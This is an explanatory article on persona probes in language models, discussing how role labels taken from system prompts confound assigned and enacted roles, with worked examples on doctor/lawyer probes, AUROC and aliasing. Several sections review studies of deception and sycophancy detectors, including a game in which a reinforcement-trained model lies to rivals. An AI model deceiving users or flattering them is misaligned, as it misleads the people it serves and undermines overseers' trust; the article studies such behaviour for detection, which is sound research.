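# Role assignment by instruction as a labelling shortcut for persona probes

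## Assigned roles, enacted roles and what a probe measures

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer as many different characters. Developers often name a role in the system prompt, the text that comes before the user's first message: a tutor, a travel agent, a support clerk. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,309 system prompts in which over 90% contained role or identity instructions. A persona probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a model computes while processing text to predict which role the model is playing.

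What does a persona probe measure when its labels come from the system prompt? Suppose a researcher tells a model "You are a doctor", asks it a few hundred questions and records its activations as it answers. The researcher repeats this with "You are a lawyer", then trains a probe on half of the recordings and tests it on the other half. The probe tells the two sets apart with almost no mistakes.

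If a probe is trained on responses labelled "doctor" because the model was told to be one, it could be detecting at least five things. It may detect traces of the word "doctor" in the context, or the fact that the model was given any role at all. If the responses drifted towards medicine, it may only detect medical topics. It may detect doctor-like wording ("presents with", "rule out"), which a model can produce on any topic. Or it may detect conduct as a doctor, such as what the model asks before it gives an opinion, what it treats as urgent, and what it will not do without an examination. Most people who hear that a model "is acting as a doctor" would take it to mean the conduct.

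Comparing two assigned roles removes some of these confounds. Both prompts tell the model to adopt a role, so the presence of an instruction cannot separate doctor from lawyer, though it can separate doctor from a model with no role. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues compared each of six occupational roles with a model given no role, and they gave every role the same 90 questions so that the topics matched. Between 36% and 84% of the squared length of each role's vector lay along a single direction common to all six. They ruled out answer length and a formatting instruction as explanations for this direction, but did not establish what it represents. It could represent having been given a role, or no longer being the default assistant.

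There is also some evidence for the wording candidate. In *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation*, Liang, Lai and colleagues (2025) prompted models to answer medical exam questions as clinicians of different grades, from medical student to attending physician. They then silenced the neurons that responded most to a given role. Accuracy fell about as much when the silenced neurons belonged to a different role, and they concluded that the prompts mainly change linguistic style. However, a multiple-choice exam gives a model little opportunity to act like a doctor. The roles also all came from one profession, so the result is more relevant to differences between a student and a resident than between a doctor and a lawyer.

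### Assigned and enacted roles

The assigned role is the one the prompt gives the model, regardless of what the model then does. The enacted role is the one the model shows through what it writes, attends to, takes responsibility for and declines to do.

Social scientists made a similar distinction for people long ago. In the encyclopedia entry *Role*, the psychologist Theodore Sarbin separates the expectations attached to a position from its enactment, which is what the occupant "does and says". Some enactments of a position are much more convincing than others. Different instructions can also lead to the same enactment. Sarbin recounts an experiment in which people pretending to be hypnotised behaved indistinguishably from people who had gone through a hypnotic procedure. People also take on roles that no one assigned them. Ralph Turner, who wrote the sociological half of the entry, mentions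 families in a disaster where a parent became childlike and dependent and a child took over the leadership. An observer judges enactment from conduct, so using these terms doesn't require a view about a model's inner life.

A model may not enact its assigned role, and it may enact one that no prompt assigned. For example, a model prompted with "You are a lawyer" may answer as an AI offering legal information. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) found this to be typical for roles close to a chatbot's ordinary work, such as researcher, debugger and lawyer. The models took up the task but kept their identity as an AI. When Qwen 3 32B was assigned the role of economist and asked where it came from, it named the Alibaba laboratory that had developed it. The assigned role is clear in such cases, but the enacted role is something like an AI assistant doing legal or economic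 work, and reasonable judges could disagree about whether a model prompted to be a lawyer is then playing one weakly or not at all. The enacted role depends on how the model behaves, so it can also vary from one answer to the next under a single prompt. Lu and colleagues asked questions like "Who are you?", which invite a model to talk about being a model, whereas a question about a breach of contract might have drawn an answer that reads like a lawyer's.

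A model can enact part of a doctor's role without being assigned it. For example, when a user reports an hour of severe stomach pains, a model with no assigned role might take a patient's history, asking where the pain is, how bad it is and how often it returns before offering an opinion. Models don't do this reliably. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a study participant who left out exactly those details and a model that suggested indigestion, when the details would probably have pointed to gallstones. Andrew Bean, the Oxford graduate student who led the study, said that chatbots should ask follow-up questions much as doctors do. Such questions are a better marker of enactment than the absence of disclaimers, since a model can omit "I am not a doctor" without acting as one, and O'Donnell, in *AI companies have stopped warning you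 that their chatbots aren't doctors*, reports that such warnings have largely disappeared.

### Tokens, layers and attention

A probe's only input is the model's activations, so it has no direct access to either the assigned role or the enacted one. Understanding what information those activations can contain requires a short account of how a model works.

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each vector passes through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B, 80 in Llama 3.3 70B), which update it in turn. The vector for one token at one layer is an activation, or hidden state, written *h* below. After the last layer, the model converts the current token's vector into probabilities for the next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

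Inside a layer, one component works on each token's vector separately. The other component, attention, carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, explain it through three vectors. Every token leaves behind a key, which works as an index of the kind of information stored there, and a value, which holds the information. A later token forms a query. The better the query matches an earlier key, the more of that token's value flows into the later token's activation:

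update at token *t* = Σ *a*(*t*, *s*) · value(*s*), summed over all tokens *s* up to and including *t*

The weights *a*(*t*, *s*) add up to 1, and each grows with the match between the query at *t* and the key at *s*. Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a head as reading from earlier positions and writing to the current one. For the 101st token of a text in Llama 3 70B, Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 such channels, multiplying 8 heads in each of 80 layers by 100 earlier tokens.

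In the doctor example, "doctor" is the fourth word of the prompt, and every token of the answer can draw on it at every layer. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, use an honest and a deceptive assistant as roles, and exclude the system prompt's tokens from their probes' input because the prompt contains the label. This precaution is sensible, but it doesn't remove the label's effects on later tokens. Those effects are also hard to localise. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, took the change that a persona makes around the start of the answer and inserted it into a run whose prompt had no persona text. The output moved only a small part of the way towards the persona's, and Xu concluded that the persona's influence on a longer answer is spread over the prompt and the stored keys and values.

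### Fitting and scoring a probe

Most persona probes are linear, which means that they weight each number in the activation and add up the results. A logistic-regression probe turns that sum into a probability. In the form that *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) gives,

*p*(doctor | *h*) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each entry in *h*, *b* is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe means adjusting *w* and *b* until the doctor examples get probabilities near 1 and the lawyer examples get probabilities near 0.

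The difference-of-means direction needs no fitting. One averages the activations of each class and subtracts:

θ = μ(doctor) − μ(lawyer)

The score of a new activation is θ · *h*, which is higher the further *h* lies towards the doctor side. If μ(doctor) and μ(lawyer) are role vectors, meaning average activations over a model's responses under each role's prompts, then θ is the doctor vector minus the lawyer vector. Marks and Tegmark proposed this difference-of-means probe in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They found it about as accurate as logistic regression on true and false statements, with directions that had more influence on the model's output. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that difference of means depends only on the class averages, while logistic regression finds the direction that best separates all the training examples.

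The two directions can therefore be quite different. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models resolve conflicting instructions, compared them by their cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The cosine averaged 0.069 across layers, but both directions separated the classes cleanly. So even a perfect doctor probe doesn't show that there is only one doctor direction.

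An answer has many tokens, but the probe needs one score for the whole answer. The usual solution is mean pooling. Lu and colleagues average the activations over all the response tokens, whereas Bajwa and Poesio score each token and average the scores. For a linear score the order makes no difference, because θ · (average of *h*) equals the average of θ · *h*, but it matters if σ comes before the averaging. Pooling in either order can hurt a probe's performance. On sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false claim, Bajwa and Poesio used replies that shared a template and differed mostly at the end, and the mean-pooled probes did worse than those that read the last token. Something similar could easily happen with roles, because the sentence in which a model declines to diagnose may be the most telling part of a long answer, and an average gives it very little weight.

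Researchers commonly evaluate the scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Say three doctor answers score 9, 7 and 4, and three lawyer answers score 6, 3 and 1. The doctor answer has the higher score in eight of the nine doctor-lawyer pairs (the exception is 4 against 6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A value of 1 means perfect ordering, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every pair is in the wrong order. Unlike accuracy, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no cut-off between "doctor" and "lawyer".

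Chance is often too low a baseline for judging a probe. The best probe in *How Language Models Choose Sides* peaked at 0.97, and a classifier that had only surface features of the prompts came within 17 points of it. The paper treats that classifier as the proper baseline because a model that produces both outcomes has to encode the difference somewhere. For the doctor probe, the equivalent baseline is a program that searches the prompt for the word "doctor", which would make no mistakes.

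So far the model has written its own answers. In teacher forcing, or prefilling, the researcher supplies a finished response and records the model's activations as it processes the text. This works because, as Beckmann and Butlin note, a model runs the same computation over text it receives as over text it generates. Lu and colleagues used teacher forcing to compare two versions of Gemma 2 27B. They fed answers written by the assistant-trained version to the base version, which lacks that training, and found that the main directions along which roles differ were nearly identical in the two. Teacher forcing lets a researcher keep the wording of a response fixed while changing the role prompt. However, a supplied response shows the conduct of whoever wrote it, and the model reading it has not yet enacted anything.

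### Decoding and use

Even if the doctor probe passes every check on its accuracy, the model may not use the information that the probe extracts. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, explains this formally. A model *f* maps an input *x* to an output, producing a representation *f*ₗ(*x*) at layer *l*. A separate classifier *g* learns to predict some property *z*, here the role, from *f*ₗ(*x*), and training *g* does not change *f*. If *g* succeeds, *f*ₗ(*x*) contains information about *z*, but this does not show whether *f* uses that information to produce its output.

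Belinkov cites mixed evidence on whether models use the properties that probes can decode. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as parts of speech from a model's representations and found that removing an easily decoded property could have little effect on the model's performance. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for whether a subject is singular or plural to adjust a model's representations, and the model got better at matching verbs to subjects, so in that case the model was using the information the probe had found. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a mismatch in each direction in vision models that count objects. A probe could decode the count from some late-layer activations that had no effect on the answer, while some middle-layer activations affected the answer although a probe could recover little from them.

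Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, analysed a truth probe on a model prompted to answer deceptively. They broke the activations into thousands of simpler features and removed some of them. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped between 13% and 27% of the model's True or False answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high for the probe alone flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The contrast shrinks to 12% against 8.5% when the features are chosen on one half of the statements and tested on the other, so the first figures somewhat overstate it. Even so, much of what the probe measured had little effect on the model's answers.

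The role a probe detects in a model's activations can differ from the role the model enacts. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) studies advice personas that no prompt assigns, so the model has to infer from someone's situation which approach would suit them. A probe on the last token of the prompt identified the fitting approach 65.4% of the time, while the model's replies followed it 30.8% of the time. However, a probe on the input embeddings, the vectors that tokens have before any layer has processed them, already reached 59.9%. Much of the signal was therefore available from the words alone, so the difference between the probe's accuracy and the replies doesn't establish that the model had inferred the fitting approach and failed to act on it.

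Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found a comparable gap with assigned occupations. On questions outside a role's field, at most 35% of answers fully expressed the role under any of their conditions, including the role prompt. The activations still pointed to the right role for all six occupations in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and for five of six in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This is probably the closest published evidence to the doctor case, but it does not establish that an assigned role persists without enactment. The vectors came only from answers that a judge model had scored at least 2 out of 3 for role expression, so those answers already enacted the role to some degree, and the activations may have reflected that.

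## How persona studies obtain their labels

To train a persona probe, a researcher needs hundreds or thousands of responses, each labelled with a role. The quickest way to label them is to take the role from the prompt, so the researcher knows the label before the model responds. Alternatively, a person or another model can read every response and decide which role it shows. Many studies combine the two methods. They label by prompt, then apply a judge filter, in which a second model scores each response for role-play and the researchers drop those with low scores.

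### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues applied this combination to 275 roles, from gamer and lawyer to oracle and hive. They drew up the list with the help of another model, Claude Sonnet 4, which also wrote five system prompts for each role. The template they gave it includes example prompts for a programmer, with openings such as "You are a programmer", "Please be a programmer" and "Act as a programmer". Each example names the role and then mentions a different strength or habit.

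Every role then answered the same 240 questions, which Lu and colleagues chose because different characters should answer them differently. One is about how the model views people who take credit for others' work. With five prompts per role, this produced 1,200 responses per role, or 330,000 for each of the three models in the study.

The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, sorted the responses into three grades. In a "fully role-playing" response, the model takes on the role and doesn't mention being an AI. In a "somewhat role-playing" response, it still identifies as an AI but shows some attributes of the role. In the third grade, the model refuses or offers to help with related tasks without becoming the character. Lu and colleagues discarded the responses in this third grade.

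They treated the two remaining grades as separate roles and kept each one that had at least ten responses. A robot, for example, could produce both a "fully robot" and a "somewhat robot" vector. The 275 roles could have produced 550 vectors per model, but the actual counts were 377 for Llama 3.3 70B, 448 for Gemma 2 27B and 463 for Qwen 3 32B. A model that plays a ghost fully every time leaves no responses for "somewhat ghost", so a missing vector isn't always a failure. But ten responses out of 1,200 is a low threshold, so a "fully lawyer" vector could enter the analysis even if the model had fully played the lawyer in less than 1% of its answers.

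To compute a role vector, Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens of each retained response, then averaged over responses, in most analyses at the model's middle layer. They also collected 1,200 responses from the model as its ordinary self, using the same questions, four prompts such as "Respond as yourself" and one run with no system prompt. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two sets:

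axis = μ(default responses) − average of the "fully role-playing" role vectors

The axis lies close to the direction along which the role vectors vary most, with a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models. Four-fifths of the default responses also had a system prompt, so the axis can't simply reflect whether there was one.

The filter's scoring instructions focus on identity rather than conduct. Their examples of full role-play are a model that doesn't mention being an AI and one that gives itself another name. This works well for a ghost or a pirate but less well for a lawyer, because a model answering a question about people who steal credit may have no reason to mention AI, whichever role it is in. The judge is also not fully independent of the prompts. A single request to Claude Sonnet 4 produced both the system prompts for a role and the description the judge used, so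 an odd idea of what lawyers are like would have affected both. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their ability to elicit roles is imperfect, and suggest longer conversations or prefilled responses as alternatives.

The filter is easy to overlook because Anthropic's plain-language summary mentions only that the researchers prompted the models to adopt each persona and recorded the activations.

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues used a stricter version for their six occupations. Their prompts describe the habits and reasoning that a lawyer or a professor should show, and their judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 against a rubric written for that role. They ran the judge three times per answer and took the median. Among the answers that passed the cut-off of 2, the 3s counted for more in the role vector. Before averaging, they subtracted the activation that the same model produced on the same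 question under its default prompt:

difference for role *r* on question *q* = *h*(*r*, *q*) − *h*(default, *q*)

This removes much of what the question itself contributes. One author also checked the judge by rating 50 pairs of answers on the borderline between a 2 and a 3, and agreed with it 77.6% of the time (95% interval: 63% to 88%). Borderline cases are the hardest, so agreement over all answers is probably higher. However, the check did not cover the cut-off for including an answer in a role vector, which lies between 1 and 2.

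### Persona Vectors and its adaptations

Lu and colleagues adapted their method from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which looked for directions that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Traits, unlike occupations, have opposites, so the labels come from opposed prompts. Lu and colleagues repeated their analysis with 240 traits and give the pair of prompts for impoliteness as an example. One prompt tells the model to be impolite or harsh and not to soften its language, and the other tells it to stay polite and respectful even when giving its true opinion.

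Chen and colleagues used five pairs of positive and negative prompts for each trait and 40 questions, half for extracting the vector and half for evaluating it. They sampled ten responses to each combination of prompt and question, and a judge scored every response from 0 to 100 for the trait. They kept responses to the positive prompts that scored above 50 and responses to the negative prompts that scored below 50. The persona vector is the average activation over the tokens of the kept positive responses minus the same average for the kept negative ones.

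As with doctor and lawyer, the wording of the two instructions can still separate the classes, since one tells the model to be harsh and the other tells it to be respectful. The filter checks behaviour in both classes, whereas a comparison between a filtered role and an unfiltered default checks it in only one. But the label remains tied to the prompt, because every retained positive response comes from a positive prompt.

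Other researchers have reused the recipe, often changing the filter. *Persona Matters* (2026) applies it to models that write and grade short answers, and *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) applies it to altruism in strategic games. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), by Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, compares nine methods, one of which builds a risk-taking persona this way.

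| Study | Responses that go into the vector | Tokens averaged |
|---|---|---|
| *Persona Matters* | Those scoring at least 50 for both the trait and coherence | Response tokens (the code also computes a prompt average and the last prompt token) |
| *Persona Vectors in Games* | Whole pairs, if the positive response scores at least 50 and the negative one below 50 | Response tokens |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | All 120 responses for each pole | Response tokens |

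Filtering whole pairs keeps the same mix of questions in both classes. If the response to the positive prompt doesn't show the trait, the negative response to that question is removed too. Filtering each response separately may leave the positive class with a larger share of questions that easily draw out the trait.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) adapts the method to base models, which only continue text and don't follow instructions. It replaces the system prompt with a description of a character named Alex, followed by a situation that begins "If Alex". It still uses five opposed pairs, and the description still supplies the label.

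### Named personas for deception and sycophancy

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, used roles to build detectors for deception and sycophancy. For deception, they chose eight personas who hold back information, including a spin doctor, a gatekeeper and a cover-up operator, and seven who disclose it, including a whistleblower, a fact checker and an archivist. Each persona had two versions of its instruction and answered ten questions that gave it a chance to leave out something awkward. One question was what to tell a colleague taking over a project with a bad history. For sycophancy, they used five flattering personas, five critical ones and 12 questions. Both sets also included a default assistant as a reference point.

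Mahadik and Skapars labelled each persona by the group they had assigned it to. They averaged the activations at layer 14 of Llama 3.2-3B over the output tokens only, then over questions and instructions, to get one vector per persona. Each deception vector summarises about 20 responses, compared with up to 1,200 in the study by Lu and colleagues. Mahadik and Skapars did not use a judge to filter responses, so a response counts as a spin doctor's even if the model disclosed everything.

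Mahadik and Skapars subtracted the overall average from the vectors and found the direction of greatest variation. This direction cleanly separated the deceptive personas from the honest ones, and the default assistant fell near the honest group. They call the direction unsupervised because the calculation uses no class labels, but they had picked the personas to form two opposed groups, and the difference between such groups is likely to dominate the variation among 15 vectors.

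Using many personas makes a probe less likely to rely on role names as a shortcut. A probe for "doctor" against "lawyer" could depend on one word in each prompt, but no single role name marks all eight deceptive personas. Their shared theme, concealing damaging facts, could come from the instructions or from the answers.

Mahadik and Skapars later compared their directions with behaviour, using five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets. Both the main direction and the simple difference between the groups transferred to some extent without further training. They also trained probes using only each response's positions along the top three persona directions. When the training and test datasets differed, these probes usually did better than probes trained on the full activations, though some did worse when both came from the same dataset. These results are useful evidence that the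 personas capture something beyond their own prompts. They are weaker evidence about enactment, because in at least two of the five deception datasets the model is explicitly told to lie, and a direction that detects instructions to conceal would also do well on those.

### Honest and dishonest instruction pairs

Deception research offers the purest labels by construction. The design comes from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, who took a set of simple factual statements and placed each one under two opposed instructions. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the steps:

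1. Take a statement such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. Insert it as the model's reply after the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world".
3. Insert the same reply after the same instruction with "deceptive" in place of "honest".
4. Discard the last five tokens of the reply, so that it breaks off at around "The blue whale is the".
5. Record the activations at the remaining reply tokens, and train a logistic-regression probe to predict which instruction came before them.

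Bajwa and Poesio followed the same plan with 306 true facts and the prompts "You are an honest AI assistant" and "You are a deceptive AI assistant". They say they cut off the end of the reply because a deceptive assistant would not state the fact correctly, so the text has to stop while a false ending is still possible.

The training data uses teacher forcing, so the model produces no behaviour to check. The label records only which instruction the model received. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say that the difference in activations should represent the model's intent to complete the fact deceptively. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the training data is equally consistent with the difference arising because the model read the word "deceptive".

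Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and no other factor accounted for more than 3%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%. They conclude that the pairs capture deceptive intent rather than the content of the statements. The result is also to be expected if each probe learned to detect its own instruction, because changing the pair would then change what the probe detects.

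Some researchers tune the wording of the instructions. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports a search over ten instruction pairs and every layer to find the best probe for each Chinese model in the study. One of the instructions is "Portray yourself as a dishonest communicator". The evaluation used correct and incorrect answers from the TruthfulQA benchmark, among other data, so information about truth influenced the result only through the choice of instruction. The training labels still came from the prompt.

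### Which tokens the probe reads

In most of these studies, the probe reads only the response, because the prompt contains the label. In AI Liar, one of Bajwa and Poesio's test sets, only the system prompt differs between the honest and deceptive versions, so the two would be "trivially separable as text" for a probe that could read it. Bajwa and Poesio therefore use a mask, a list of the tokens that the probe may read. In the example they print from their training data, the mask lists 7 of the 56 tokens.

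Bajwa and Poesio place the mask wherever they think the property appears, which is not always in the response. Their probe for high-stakes situations is applied to the user's message, because a failing dam is dangerous whatever the assistant replies. A researcher who wants to measure the enacted role has good reason to leave out the prompt.

However, the mask can't keep the label out of the response. The prompt still influences the response through attention, and the model may also write the label itself. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found that Llama explicitly names its own role in roughly a quarter of its role-prompted answers. When they removed those answers and repeated the analysis, every vector was still closest to its own role, so the role's name was not the only thing separating the classes. The removal did change the average direction for two roles, a mergers-and-acquisitions lawyer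 and an athlete.

A few methods don't use the model's responses. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) takes activations from the final token of the trait prompt, for example one that tells the model it is outgoing and energetic. For several of their trait descriptions, Kocielnik and colleagues take activations over 16 snippets of neutral text. A direction obtained either way could still influence behaviour, but its labels contain no information about how the model behaved.

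### Validation against the prompt

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, turned persona vectors into a tool for people who design their own chatbots. The user writes a system prompt, and the tool displays how empathetic, toxic or sycophantic the resulting chatbot is likely to be. The vectors come from the Persona Vectors recipe, with 400 responses for each of eight traits and the same judge filter. The scores that users see come from somewhere else. The tool takes the activation *a* at the last token of the user's system prompt and measures how far it extends along the persona vector *b*:

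score = (*a* · *b*) / ‖*b*‖

The chatbot has not written anything at this point, so the score is a prediction.

Karny and colleagues tested how well the requested level of a trait explained the score. They asked Claude Haiku to write five system prompts for each level from 1 to 5, or 25 per trait. *R*², the share of the variation in scores that the levels account for, was between 0.73 and 0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, about 0.56 for sycophancy and encouragement, and 0.34 for hallucination. These figures are probably a little high because the same prompts were used to choose the best layer.

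This test can show that the scores follow the strength of a request. A prompt that asks for a lot of empathy scores higher than one that asks for a little, which is useful and wasn't guaranteed, since the vectors came from responses and the scores come from prompts. But both quantities in the comparison describe the prompt, so the *R*² for funniness would be exactly the same if the chatbot ignored every instruction to be funny. The pattern across traits is also a reason for caution, because the weakest result is for hallucination, which a chatbot can't easily produce on request.

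Shorter prompts also got more extreme scores than longer prompts with similar content. Karny and colleagues suggest that averaging over more tokens adds noise, but they describe the score as coming from a single token, so the cause remains unclear.

The problem also affects their main finding about users. Eighty people designed an emotional-support chatbot and guessed how strongly it would show each trait. Their guesses differed from the persona scores on 11 of 15 traits, and Karny and colleagues conclude that people misjudge how their chatbots will behave. They may be right, but wrong scores would explain the differences equally well. One participant did report that the tool gave honesty a low priority and that the chatbot then presented false information. The website stored every conversation, so the judge that had filtered the training responses could also have scored those chats to test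 the predictions directly.

### The case for labels by construction

The most obvious advantage of labels by construction is their cost. No person could read 330,000 responses per model, and having even a small judge model read them is a considerable expense. A label from the prompt is free, and anyone with the same prompts can reproduce it exactly. A judge's scores, by contrast, can vary between runs, and they may change when a company updates or withdraws the judge model.

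Instruction also makes it easy to balance the classes, because a researcher can generate as many examples of each as the experiment needs. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, used both kinds of label on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. When the system prompt told the model to be honest or deceptive, the instruction was the label. When the prompt only described a situation with an incentive to deceive, a judge decided whether the model had done so. The model seldom made things up in this second setting, with an average fabrication score of 6.2 out of 100, so Luikham had few examples to work with. Luikham had also planned to study distortion but dropped it because spontaneous examples were too hard to obtain.

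The judge makes mistakes, too. Luikham labelled 120 responses by hand and agreed with the judge on 85% of them for fabrication and 82% for omission. Some errors followed a pattern. The judge sometimes marked a response as an omission because it left out a detail the user didn't need, and sometimes missed an omission in a response that also contained a fabrication. A probe trained on these labels may learn to reproduce those errors. A label from the prompt can't contain such errors, because it doesn't depend on the response. However, Luikham suggests that the judge's less consistent labels may have helped by making probes less likely to rely on features specific to one setting.

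Labels taken from behaviour can also have confounds. In another of their nine methods, which used no instructions, Kocielnik and colleagues showed the model 32 versions of a card game in which turning over more cards brings more reward and more risk. They ranked the versions by how many cards the model would turn over and compared the top half with the bottom half. These labels come entirely from the model's choices. But a model presumably turns over more cards when the odds are good, so the resulting direction may represent favourable odds rather than a willingness to take risks.

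The strongest argument for prompt labels is that models often follow instructions. In Luikham's data, responses under an honest instruction scored 0.0 for fabrication and 1.1 for omission, while responses under a deceptive instruction scored 92.8 and 80.2. For lies told on request, the instruction predicts the behaviour well, so checking each response would change few labels.

Role assignment is a less reliable label for occupations. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, given a role prompt, produced a coherent answer that fully expressed the role for 80% of questions from the role's own field and about 26% of other questions. The remaining answers are not all failures, because a partial expression of a role can still be genuine. But if a researcher labels every answer "lawyer" because the prompt assigned that role, the label will correspond to a full enactment mainly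 when the questions are about law, even though it always records the assignment correctly.

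## Why labels set by the prompt cannot tell assignment from enactment

Reaching 99% accuracy does not show that a probe trained on labels from the prompt measures the role the model is playing. The argument for this has four steps.

1. Fitting a probe uses only a list of activations and a list of labels. What the researcher calls the labels makes no difference.
2. Suppose that the assigned role and the enacted role agree on every training response. The list of labels is then the same whichever of the two the researcher had in mind.
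3. Identical activations and labels produce an identical probe. Logistic regression, for example, chooses *w* and *b* to minimise

   loss = −Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

   where *y* is 1 for "doctor" and 0 otherwise, and *p* is the probability that the probe gives to "doctor". Replacing "assigned" with "enacted" changes no *y*, so training on one label is the same optimisation as training on the other. The difference-of-means direction doesn't change either, because both class averages stay the same.
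4. If the test responses come from the same procedure as the training responses, the two labels agree on them too. The probe then gets the same score against both.

This situation is called aliasing. Two candidate labels agree on all the training data, so we cannot tell from the data which one a probe has learned. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. The probe might detect the assignment, the conduct, or a mixture of the two, and its accuracy would look the same.

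### A thousand responses

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 responses, 500 had a prompt that assigned the role of doctor, and the model enacted that role in 450 of them. The other 500 had a different prompt, but the model acted as a doctor in 10 of them anyway.

| | Model enacts a doctor | Model does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt assigns "doctor" | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Prompt does not | 10 | 490 | 500 |
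| Total | 460 | 540 | 1,000 |

A probe that perfectly detected the assignment, and only the assignment, would still score 94% against the enacted role, because it would be right about the 450 and the 490. Most people would take that score as good evidence that the probe measures enactment.

Filtering the responses with a judge makes the result look even better. If the judge is accurate and the researcher drops the 60 mismatched responses, the same probe scores 940 out of 940, or 100%. It scores 0% on the 60 mismatches, whereas a probe that detects only enactment would score 100% on both sets. The filter therefore cleans the labels but removes the only responses that distinguish the two probes.

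Lu and colleagues' filter checks the role responses but not the default ones. In the example, a filter like this would drop the 50 failures and keep the 10 unassigned doctors. The assignment probe would then score 940 out of 950, or 98.9%, and its 10 errors would be easy to dismiss as noise.

Filtering is still reasonable, since without it a tenth of the responses labelled "doctor" would not enact the role. But researchers could keep the rejected responses out of training and score the finished probe on them. This test would be imperfect, because many rejected responses are refusals and may be unusual in other ways, but it would take very little extra work.

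### The ally and the rival

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a game in which aliased labels can be deliberately separated. The game concerns honesty rather than occupations, and the user holds the roles. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. In the main version, the model answers with a letter, and the code linking letters to bits changes on every trial, so the letter alone doesn't reveal which bit the model gave.

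Each trial has a true bit and a prescribed answer, which are equal on every ally trial and opposite on every rival trial. A probe trained to find the true bit on ally trials is therefore also a probe for the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement "perfect aliasing". The ally trials correspond to the 940 matched responses in the example, and the rival trials to the 60 mismatches.

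It follows that the probe's two AUROCs on rival trials must sum to one. For truth, the positive examples are the trials whose true bit is 1. For the prescribed answer, the positive and negative trials swap places, because a rival should hear 1 exactly when the true bit is 0. The scores themselves don't change, since there is only one probe. Every pair that was in the right order is now in the wrong order, and a tie counts as half either way:

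AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1 − AUROC(truth)

Jayabahu checked this at 751 combinations of experiment and layer and found no deviation beyond rounding error, although the check could only reveal mistakes in the code. The same identity holds for the 60 mismatched doctor responses, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 for assignment on them must have an AUROC of 0.1 for enactment.

The main experiment used a version of Gemma-2-9B trained by reinforcement learning to play the game. The model lied on every rival trial. At the final layer, a truth probe trained only on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. An AUROC of 0.006 is an almost perfect ordering in reverse, so it does not show that the model had hidden or lost the truth. By the identity, the first probe's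 AUROC for the prescribed answer is 0.994.

The mixed probe also trained on more data, 700 examples against about 350 for the ally-only probe, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. The result shows that the true bit was still recoverable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. Too little data would be more likely to push the ally-only probe towards 0.5 than towards 0, so it is probably not the main reason for the reversal.

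A larger limitation is that the prompt states the bit, so the mixed probe may be detecting a leftover copy of it. Jayabahu also tried a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In Gemma, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. But this version doesn't reproduce the main result, because reinforcement learning did not produce a model that deceived only rivals.

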